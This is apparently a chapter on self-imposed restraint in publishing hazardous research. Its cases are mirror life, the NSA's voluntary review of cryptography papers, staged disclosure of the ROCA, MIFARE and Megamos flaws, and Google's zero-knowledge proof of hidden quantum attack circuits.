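A norm can fail even if all its supporters keep to it, because the people who reject it are likely to be those who think the work safest or most valuable. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) list three reasons why someone might go ahead: they reject the scientific warnings, believe they can control the risks, or think mirror life would make a controllable weapon. Kalra and colleagues also write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, although the scientists who issued the 2024 warning believe that nobody is actively pursuing one.

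Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, thinks the appeal should now be directed at funders and publishers, because scientists need both for their careers. If funders and publishers refused to support the work, most open research would stop. Their refusal would do less to stop a company with its own money, as the horsepox project showed, or a secret government programme. Lentzos also recalls that many studies appeared soon after the United States lifted its three-year funding pause on dangerous pathogen research in 2017, as though work had continued during the pause. The timing does not prove that, and the pause applied only to new federal funding for selected studies, so it did not restrict other research.

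Kalra and colleagues recommend early cooperation with China, monitoring, and other compliance checks. They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is doing so. DNA manufacturers could help by refusing to sell strands of mirror DNA long enough to resemble a genome. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror life. The method might expose a secret project, but by the time it found the organism in the wild, it would probably be too late.

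### Does a warning spread the idea?

People can follow a norm only if they know about it, so its organisers have to explain publicly what they fear, and this may give someone the idea. The 2024 appeal warned publicly that a mirror bacterium might cause unprecedented harm, and the technical report discussed how people might come to make one. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and co-author of the appeal, has said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published".

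The case for publishing was still strong. The idea had been in print since 1992, several governments had openly funded work towards it, and the scientists involved were getting closer without seeing the danger. Secrecy would have kept the warning from the people most likely to build a mirror bacterium by mistake. An attacker could not act on the warning soon, since even the best laboratories lack both the components and a method for assembling them. But the warning will remain in print, so an attacker could use it later if the technology became cheap. Consulting specialists privately before publication limited the risk, because if they had found a fatal flaw in Esvelt's argument, nobody would have needed to publicise it.

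Publicity has also been hard to control. Scientists left Asilomar believing they had calmed the public, but newspapers that had mostly ignored the subject began to print alarming headlines. The mirror life warning received wide coverage at first, but the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth was shocked at how few people outside science seemed to notice. The lack of attention may have kept the idea from some dangerous readers, but it also left governments under less pressure to act.

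### The cost of waiting

Opponents of such norms can point to 1974, when scientists postponed valuable experiments because of a danger that turned out to be minimal. Watson, who had signed the letter, later criticised colleagues for delaying research over "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Ellington makes a similar objection to the mirror life appeal. He says the transistor eventually led to social media and its harms to young people, but nobody should have stopped its development for that reason. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, adds that dramatic warnings about hypothetical threats draw attention away from real ones.

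The 1974 pause delayed research only briefly. Berg has argued that erring on the side of caution helped the field succeed, and Berg and Singer credit it with avoiding restrictive national laws. Both had reason to think well of a decision they helped make, and nobody can know what Congress would have done otherwise. Still, it was reasonable to spend seven months checking a danger that nobody could yet rule out, even though the technique proved safe.

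A norm against mirror life could last for decades, so it needs a different defence. Its supporters argue that mirror bacteria would offer little that scientists cannot get in other ways. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the appeal, notes in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that people once hoped to use mirror cells as drug factories, but that advances in chemistry have made them unnecessary. This argument is persuasive for mirror bacteria but less so for the mirror ribosome, where the benefits Zhu hopes for are real and the danger depends on what someone else does next. Fady would accept mirror ribosomes if nobody ever put one into a living or synthetic cell, but that would require a second norm, which would have to hold after the hardest part of a mirror cell to make already existed.

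## The NSA and academic cryptographers: voluntary review before publication

In cryptography, the study of codes, the pressure for restraint came from outside the field, whereas the 1974 pause began with scientists who were among the best placed to break it. In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, wanted to see academic papers before they were published. It had no legal power to require this, so it asked, and for about a decade many researchers agreed.

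### Why the agency wanted to see the papers

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Their idea, public-key cryptography, now underlies most everyday security protocols, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford's magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material.

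*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports the government's fear that foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA would struggle to break, or learn from published papers that their existing codes were weak. Published ideas might also help others break American codes, which stay in use for a long time. Some equipment still in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030.

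In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that publishing work on encryption might break arms export laws. The letter gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* found that Meyer worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

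Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented the work of two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood on the stage. The government took no action.

Hellman had already tried to avoid a clash, but NSA staff would not tell him which areas of research to stay away from. Their refusal was understandable, since a list of those areas might have revealed which codes the agency could break, but it left researchers unable to judge the hazard for themselves.

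The next dispute concerned a patent. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order stated no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After widespread protests, the government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. These orders could restrain only people who applied for patents, and most academics published their ideas without applying for one.

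The agency's other legal options were also weak. A Justice Department memorandum of May 1978, quoted in Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they stopped private researchers from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Inman tried to get a new law drafted, but it had no chance in Congress. He then made his case in public, which no NSA director had done before. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in Technology's Stories, quotes him as saying that some people worried the government had too much power over outside cryptology, but "my concern is that the government has too little".

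### The Public Cryptography Study Group

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Davida was also a member.

The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They had not sought security clearances, so they accepted the need for some restraint as a working hypothesis. In 1981 they recommended a trial of voluntary review.

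Under this system, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could decline to take part, and those who took part could ignore the result.

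Only Davida dissented. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government controls. An advisory committee of the National Science Foundation (NSF) also opposed the plan as a threat to the foundation's mission of supporting basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

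Davida had reason to fear compulsion, since Pierce reports that the NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws if researchers did not cooperate. But in 1987 the agency still had no authority to require review of independent research.

### What happened to the papers

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study for Congress, puts the total at about 200 by 1984. Authors were free to refuse the agency's requests, but the agency said that of the nine papers it had challenged, six were modified and three withdrawn.

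Pierce nevertheless judged in 1984 that the system had failed. He repeated a claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, but the claim came from a 1982 book, published when the system was new. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field had a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 200 submissions by 1984 were probably a large share of its output. MIT routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography results when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

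Pierce describes a voluntary censorship scheme from the First World War that largely failed because the censored information appeared in publications that had not joined. A scheme in the Second World War worked better, with a narrow code that specified which kinds of military information to withhold. Cryptographers had less guidance, and often had to submit a paper to learn what the NSA objected to.

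The figures also omit papers that authors never submitted and research that they never began. One cryptographer turned down an NSF grant for fear that the NSA would control the work.

The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, a breakthrough that could do serious damage, might slip through. It had already missed one while reviewing NSF grant applications. The agency approved an application from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a public-key system that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. According to the internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". As with the flu experiments, reviewers of a proposal had to predict what the research would find. By the time they could see the result, it was spreading quickly. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people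 asked MIT for the technical report.

### The Merkle paper

By 1989 Merkle, then a researcher at Xerox, had designed a way to encrypt data quickly in ordinary software, when most encryption needed expensive equipment. Xerox showed Merkle's paper to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a program. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that, according to Xerox executives, the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that the company not publish it. An NSA spokeswoman said that the agency had no record of a review and that it approved about 93% of the papers it received.

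Xerox held the paper back. Its vice president for research called this a business decision that had nothing to do with pressure from the NSA. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, had heard that Xerox feared losing the NSA as a customer.

By then other people had copies. Xerox had distributed the paper without conditions for several months, according to *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989). A colleague whom Merkle had asked to review the paper was concerned about the restriction and gave Gilmore a copy. On 13 July Gilmore posted the text on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, which distributed it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. He also offered printed copies for $10.

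Gilmore had not broken any criminal law, and Xerox decided not to sue. Merkle had not asked him to release the paper, and he sent the same sites a short letter saying he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

The author's employer had decided against publication, apparently with the NSA's encouragement, but one person with a copy was able to release the paper anyway. If ten people have copies and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing the paper despite a refusal, the chance that it gets out is about 65%. The true chance may be higher, because people can also pass copies on. The colleague who disliked the restriction only had to find someone more determined to publish the paper. Copies of a suppressed paper are therefore likely to reach the people most willing to release it.

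The refusal also gave Gilmore a reason to act. He told Markoff he wanted to make a point about the suppression of valuable information. In his announcement, he described the benefits of better encryption and explained why posting the paper was legal, but did not address what the NSA might lose.

A request for secrecy would have been more likely to work before Xerox sent out the first copies. The Study Group's system had the same weakness, because authors often shared a paper with colleagues before or while the agency reviewed it. Hellman thought researchers who could not publish a paper would give a hundred talks about it.

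### A reviewer with a stake in the outcome

The NSA knew more than any other reviewer about which papers endangered codes. But it had an interest in secrecy, because its own work became harder when foreign governments adopted stronger codes. Banks, businesses and computer users bore most of the harm if a useful paper stayed secret.

The agency also knew less about the benefits of publishing than about the harms. Inman recalled that in the 1970s he was puzzled by the academics' interest in encryption, because the only early buyers other than governments were drug dealers. He visited researchers and industry leaders in California and learned that commercial computer systems would need protection that the government was not going to provide.

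In the simple model, a single reviewer who underrates the benefit of publishing by 1 approves a harmful paper (V = −1) 2% of the time but blocks half of the good ones (V = +1). In the H5N1 dispute, NIH, which had paid for the flu research, had the opposite interest, in favor of publication.

Up to 1984, the NSA challenged fewer than one in 20 of the papers it received. But a reviewer that relies on goodwill has to object sparingly, or authors will stop sending papers. The low rate may therefore reflect the agency's weak position as much as its judgement.

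The agency's role in the Data Encryption Standard, a civilian cipher that the government adopted in 1977, is clearer evidence of bias. The NSA tried to persuade IBM, which had designed the cipher, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which left an attacker 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it, calling the allegation "totally false". Documents declassified later showed that his statements were misleading at best. He now says the aim was to protect people and companies against everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

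This makes it hard to take the agency's other judgements on trust, and its reasons for challenging the nine papers have stayed secret. The three withdrawn papers may have exposed a weakness in American codes, threatened only to make foreign messages harder to read, or been harmless. The authors' compliance doesn't show that the challenges were justified, because people who cannot see the evidence may comply out of caution. Some may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the NSA, which began awarding its own research grants around that time.

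The appeals committee was a sensible safeguard because the NSA did not appoint most of its members. But it could correct the agency's bias only if an author appealed and the members could see the secret evidence.

### Did open publication make people safer?

The NSA had a serious case for controlling cryptography in 1977. Even Hellman acknowledged, in a memo to Stanford's lawyer, that tight control had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that circumstances had changed because businesses now kept valuable information on computers, so weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security. Wallerstein gave a similar warning in 1982, saying that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by manipulating data and that too much secrecy could hinder the defence against such attacks.

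Later events mostly supported Hellman. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people had adopted the new methods more slowly than he had expected, so intelligence gathering suffered less than he had feared. He had also come to share Hellman's worry about poorly protected private computers, and cited the theft of part of the design of the F-35 fighter jet. He said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly good encryption could become available. In 2020 the NSA inducted Diffie into its Cryptologic Hall of Honor.

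Inman's change of mind is good evidence because he had led the argument for secrecy. But the slow adoption of encryption does not prove that publication was harmless. The government kept some strong systems out of national standards and restricted exports of encryption products, and both measures probably reduced the harm from the published papers. Only the NSA knows how much foreign traffic it could no longer read.

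*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) cites a wider argument for openness from a 1982 Academy review, which concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and ultimately weaken American security. That conclusion was about policy for science as a whole, and a particular paper could still have done more harm than good.

Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. In December 1997 GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, revealed that it had discovered the main public-key methods several years before the academics did (Schneier 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*). GCHQ had kept its work secret for more than two decades, but researchers at Stanford and MIT still rediscovered the methods independently. If Diffie and Hellman had withheld their paper, another group would probably have published the idea eventually.

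Hellman does not think he made the decision well, even though it turned out well. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, said that researchers with a breakthrough naturally want to tell people about it, so they are not neutral judges either.

The voluntary system lasted about ten years. Inman said that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. At first the agency dealt with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another and many of whom depended on federal grants. By 1989 it also had to deal with people like Gilmore, who pointed out in his announcement that he sold nothing to the NSA.

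## The ROCA flaw: disclosure in stages with a deadline

Under the NSA's review system, a challenged paper might never be published. People who find security flaws in computer products usually follow a procedure that assumes publication, called coordinated disclosure. The discoverer tells the manufacturer privately, sets or agrees on a publication date, and publishes on that date. Meanwhile, the manufacturer prepares a fix and gets it to customers.

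A researcher's career depends on publishing, while a manufacturer may prefer that nobody ever hears of the flaw. If publication required the manufacturer's consent, the manufacturer could block it. A fixed deadline prevents this while still giving customers some protection.

This kind of staged disclosure raises the value of publishing, because a paper about a flaw does much less harm once most customers have the fix. Unlike the version in the simple model, it rarely includes a chance to stop.

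### Nine months from report to paper

An RSA key has a public part, which anyone may see, and a private part, which its owner uses to sign documents and read encrypted messages. In January 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations found that software on Infineon's security chips produced weak keys. Anyone with enough computing power could work out the private part from the public part without touching the device.

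The discoverers' account, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), estimates that breaking one key of the most common length costs $20,000 to $40,000. Their conference paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimates that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports and laptops.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2017 | The researchers told Infineon and agreed to wait eight months |
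| 30 August | They told the Estonian authorities |
| 16 October | They announced the flaw and released a tool for checking keys, but not the method of attack |
| Within about a week | Two outside cryptographers had a working attack |
| 25 October | Estonia released a software update for its identity cards |
| 30 October | The researchers published the full paper |
| 3 November | Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards |
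| 1 April 2018 | Almost 300,000 cards that nobody had updated lost their certificates permanently |

Estonia had more at stake than most countries because its 1.3 million people use their ID cards to sign contracts, bank and vote online. The flaw affected around 800,000 cards, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), by the country's Information System Authority (RIA).

Yet Estonia learned of the flaw seven months after Infineon did, and from the researchers rather than its suppliers. Infineon told a newspaper that Gemalto, which produced the cards, was responsible for informing Estonia. According to ERR News' *Paper*, Gemalto said it was still working out how the information had spread. RIA later concluded, in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), that international warning systems had also failed Estonia because they were designed for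 attacks that had already done damage.

The public announcement came 257 days after the private report to Infineon, but Estonia had only 47 days' notice. An embargo can give the manufacturer ample time and still leave little for the people who depend on the product. The researchers and Infineon set its length between themselves, and they could hardly have consulted every customer without risking a leak.

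### What the first announcement gave away

On 16 October the researchers said they would hold back the method for two weeks to give people time to change their keys. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange tried to work it out without waiting. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) reports that they had the main ideas within a day. Within a week they had sent the researchers attack software that ran faster than the original, although neither was working on it full time.

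Much of what they needed came from the checking tool, whose source code was public. To identify weak keys, the tool had to test for the pattern that made them weak. The unpublished paper's title also fit their guess about which known technique the attack used. They stress that their work was not independent, because they started from the announcement. The researchers who found the flaw also confirmed one of their guesses and pointed out a way to speed up the attack. An attacker would not have had the researchers' help, but could have tested guesses by trying to break keys.

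The tool gave attackers their best clue, but without it companies and governments could not have found out which of their keys to replace. An online service that answered only yes or no would have revealed less than published code, but it would not have kept the pattern secret for long, because some of the same researchers had already reported in 2016 that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random.

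The disclosure on 16 October effectively published the ROCA attack to expert readers. The two-week delay before the full paper still kept the method from people who could have followed the paper but not worked out the attack themselves. Google later tried to reveal less by proving that it had certain quantum circuits while keeping them hidden.

Estonian officials treated the later date, when the full paper was published, as decisive. According to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, the police said the first announcement gave them no reason to suspend any certificates. In early November, the prime minister said publication of the full paper had raised the risk to a critical level. Bernstein and Lange had developed a working attack more than a week earlier.

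Waiting was still defensible, because Estonia had no update to offer until 25 October. Suspending the cards earlier would have cut people off from public services with no way to restore their access. The official reassurances were harder to defend. The authorities had said that the cost made large-scale vote fraud inconceivable, apparently based on an estimate of €80,000 per card. Bernstein and Lange thought the true cost was thousands of times lower.

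The suspension went fairly well. Owners could update their cards from home or at a police station, and by the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). RIA knew of no case in which anyone had abused the flaw, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine. Bernstein and Lange's best guess was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and been quietly using it, though they offered no direct evidence.

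### Why the reviewers missed it

The flawed software had been in certified products since at least 2012. German and French authorities had certified security systems that included it, relying on tests by specialist laboratories, but neither the authorities nor the laboratories noticed the weakness.

In *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, Švenda (2025), one of the discoverers, describes how that can happen. The manufacturer knows its design well but knows less about advanced attacks, and it wants to get the product to market. The testing laboratory knows the attacks but has too little time and does not want to lose the manufacturer as a customer. The certifying authority usually does no testing of its own. Academics have time and a reason to look for flaws but seldom see the design.

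Certification also rewarded secrecy by giving a product extra points if attackers would find it hard to obtain details of its design. This made the details hard for outside researchers to obtain too. Most of the flaws on Švenda's list of publicly known flaws in such hardware, which goes back to 1996, were found by academics and independent laboratories. He cautions that manufacturers may find many flaws that they never report.

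As of May 2025, Švenda's group still could not get samples of the newer Estonian card without signing a confidentiality agreement that would have stopped them from publishing. Such an agreement restores the manufacturer's veto over publication, which a disclosure deadline is supposed to remove.

### Do deadlines work, and how long should they be?

A deadline is useful only if the prospect of publicity makes manufacturers act. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence, using combined records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a security information site. Once a flaw was public, a manufacturer that had not yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment as before.

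That study compares flaws that became public at different times, which may also differ in other ways. It also measures when companies release fixes, not when customers install them. But it supports the main assumption behind deadlines, that companies fix flaws sooner when outsiders know about them.

The argument against a long embargo is that somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates of how often that happens.

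Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws for RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The holders had kept these flaws secret and knew how to exploit them. After a year, outsiders had found about 5.7% of them, and the average flaw stayed secret for almost seven years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android flaws, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

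The studies sampled different kinds of flaws. Many people hunt for bugs in popular browsers, often for a reward, and several people find each of the easy ones. A collection of secret flaws contains those that other people have so far missed, so one would expect a lower rate of rediscovery. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and told nobody, so both estimates may be too low for the discoveries that matter most.

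If the chance of rediscovery stays constant over time, these rates imply a 4% to 14% chance that someone else finds a flaw during an eight-month embargo, and an 11% to 36% chance over two years. Neither range fits ROCA very well, because other experts already knew from the 2016 paper where to look.

Both studies predate AI systems that search code for flaws. If many people run similar systems on the same software, they will tend to find the same flaws, so old rediscovery rates are a weak basis for setting embargoes now. Švenda expects both attackers and ordinary users to rely on language models.

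Google has since begun testing earlier public warnings of flaws. Project Zero, its team for finding security flaws, normally gives manufacturers 90 days to produce a fix. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it also announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. The announcement omits the technical details and is meant to warn companies that build on the product that a fix is coming. Big Sleep, a Google project that uses AI to find flaws, joined the trial. Under such a policy, Estonia might have learned in February that Infineon's software had a problem, but attackers might have learned this too and known which keys to study.

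### MIFARE Classic: a court lets the paper appear

A manufacturer that objects to the publication date can ask a court to change it. The Dutch company NXP tried this in 2008 over the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card used for public transport and building access. The company said two billion had been sold.

On Friday 7 March 2008, a team at Radboud University in Nijmegen opened a secured door with a cloned card. Garcia and Jacobs, who were both involved, recount in *The Fall of a Tiny Star* (2016) that the university contacted the Dutch government immediately. Two government codebreaking experts checked the result the next day, and NXP heard about it on Sunday. The cards controlled entry to ministries and military bases, which strengthened their entry checks that weekend. The university told the public on 12 March but withheld the technical details until a conference in October.

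NXP wanted to delay publication until 2010. When the university refused, the company sued the university and Bart Jacobs, who led the research group. On 18 July the judge ruled for the researchers. According to Radboud University (2008), the court found that the researchers had acted with due care and that a democratic society needs to learn about a product's shortcomings. According to a news report quoted in *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), the judge would have restricted publication only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society".

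Like the court, the government's experts gave an outside judgment. They had seen the work and, according to Garcia and Jacobs, did not object to publication in October. Their view was better evidence than NXP's or the researchers' own because they understood the danger and did not sell the cards.

Garcia and Jacobs write that the university's leaders were harder to persuade than the judge, because they feared damages claims large enough to close the university. A less determined institution might have withdrawn the paper before any court considered it. Some team members had privately said they would leave if the university stopped publication.

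Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz were also studying the card. In December 2007 they had presented part of their analysis in Berlin, withholding some details for fear of legal action. Their talk prompted the Nijmegen group to publicise its early work on Dutch transport cards sooner than planned. The selection effect applies to dates in the same way, because if several teams find the same flaw and each sets its own deadline, the team with the shortest deadline determines when the flaw becomes public.

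Six months was too short to replace the cards, but it was long enough for their owners to review security and add other checks. By 2014, Dutch transport companies were blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and fraud was well below its level under the old paper tickets. Most transport systems were still phasing the cards out, so even NXP's two-year delay would probably have been too short to replace them all.

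### Megamos: a court holds the paper back

Two of the Nijmegen researchers, Roel Verdult and Flavio Garcia, later studied Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys. The engine will not start unless the car recognises the chip. Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo used it. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three ways to defeat the chip.

The researchers told its manufacturer in November 2012, according to a passage of their paper quoted in SOLV (2015), and planned to present their findings the following August. Bitdefender reports that Volkswagen did not hear from them directly until May 2013. In June, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, the High Court in London granted Volkswagen a temporary order against publication. The order barred the researchers, their universities and anyone who helped them from publishing key sections. The researchers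 withdrew the paper and gave a talk without its technical core.

The paper came out in August 2015 with one sentence removed, nearly three years after the manufacturer first learned of the flaws. That interval was nine months for ROCA and seven months for MIFARE.

The order was effective against everyone it named, unlike most refusals in this field, but it could not bind other people who had the same information. The researchers had worked from a program containing the chip's secret algorithm, which according to Bitdefender had been available online since 2009. They had started the project because police told them that thieves were stealing cars in ways nobody could explain, perhaps with electronic devices that bypassed the chip.

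The delay may still have protected some drivers from thieves who could have used a published method but not developed their own. It also gave the industry time to prevent two of the three attacks, which depended on poorly configured chips. The third exploited the chip's design and worked on every car that used it, so the industry could not use the extra time to fix cars already on the road. During the delay, owners did not get the paper's advice, which included a simple defence against one of the attacks.

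The English order was a temporary measure before a full trial, and the two courts applied different law, so the different outcomes do not show that one judge assessed the danger better. Both courts had to decide a technical question quickly. In the Dutch case, the government's experts had already examined the work for their own reasons, and a court would benefit from asking for similar help.

### Why a pathogen is harder to stage

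Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people can do during it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for comparing how much a publication helps attackers and defenders.

They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could use it. As in the H5N1 dispute, the people who matter most are those who could apply a result but not discover it.

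They also ask whether defenders would have gained the knowledge anyway, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution is possible, and how hard it would be to distribute. The last two questions explain most of the difference between a software flaw and a virus.

| Hazard | Is there a good fix? | How does it reach people? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a website or program | Usually, often within weeks | The company changes the site or sends an automatic update |
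| ROCA in Estonian cards | Yes | Owners update their cards, and the state can suspend the rest |
| MIFARE and Megamos | Only partly | Many cards and chips need replacing |
| A new pathogen | Sometimes | Health services must reach each person, in many countries |

Estonia's cards happened to contain a second, sound method of encryption already, so an update could switch them over. Estonia had also built a system for updating cards remotely. According to RIA, other countries had neither that system nor the option of suspending certificates temporarily, so they had to revoke them.

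Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Even when scientists can develop one, it may take much longer than a typical embargo, and a vaccine can't be distributed automatically like a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication can be worthwhile if an effective treatment could follow within a reasonable time, but if none could, a deadline only postpones the danger.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is good advice against the unilateralist's curse, because otherwise each group can point to the others and all of them publish. It is less useful once a flaw is in millions of devices. If other researchers are close to finding it, attackers may be too, and customers need a warning whatever the rest of the field does.

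Coordinated disclosure also requires someone to tell who can fix the problem. The ROCA researchers could report the flaw to Infineon, which had the authority and a commercial reason to change its own software. A scientist who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous has no manufacturer to notify. The people who might develop a vaccine work in many laboratories, companies and countries, and telling them all would come close to publishing the discovery.

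## Google's hidden quantum circuits: proving a result without revealing it

The ROCA researchers' first announcement contained enough clues for experts to rebuild the attack. In March 2026, a team led by Google Quantum AI, the company's quantum computing group, tried to warn of a new attack without revealing how it worked. The team announced that a future quantum computer could break a common kind of encryption with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed. It published a proof that its method existed but withheld the method itself, which stayed secret for about two months.

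### What the team found

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, private messages, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. As with RSA, each user has a public key and a private one, and an ordinary computer would need billions of years to work out the private key from the public one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do this quickly. Nobody has such a machine yet, and people planning their defences need to know how large it would have to be.

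*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory, built from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are operations whose number largely determines how long the calculation takes. The best earlier design with a practical running time needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits as the new versions.

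On hardware like Google's, they estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous figure. It would run for 18 or 23 minutes, but an attacker could do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, leaving about 9 or 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to break the key and redirect the money before the payment went through.

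According to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), existing quantum computers typically have only hundreds of qubits. Encryption designed to resist quantum attacks already exists. The US government plans to finish adopting it by 2035, and Google aims to finish by 2029. The change is harder for cryptocurrencies because their users have to agree on it. Owners who have lost their keys also cannot move their coins to safety. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable.

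### How to prove a secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The security company Trail of Bits gives a simple example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, its account of testing Google's proof. Suppose a program adds two secret numbers and gets 5. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the program ran correctly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

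Google's secret was two circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer. The team proved its claim about each circuit in four steps.

1. It wrote a public program that could simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer.
2. It gave the program the secret circuit and 9,024 test inputs. A formula derived the inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not simply pick easy ones.
3. The program counted the qubits and gates. It accepted the circuit only if every answer was right and the totals were within the stated limits.
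4. Other software produced a short proof that the program had accepted the circuit, which anyone could check almost instantly.

A circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs would have less than a one in 10^39 chance of passing all the tests. An error rate of 1% or less is acceptable because the attack can tolerate occasional errors.

But the tests covered only point addition, a step that the full attack repeats 28 times and that accounts for most of its computation. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* notes that the resource estimate for the whole attack still depends on standard reasoning outside the proof. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes that engineers can keep error rates low in a machine far larger than any they have built.

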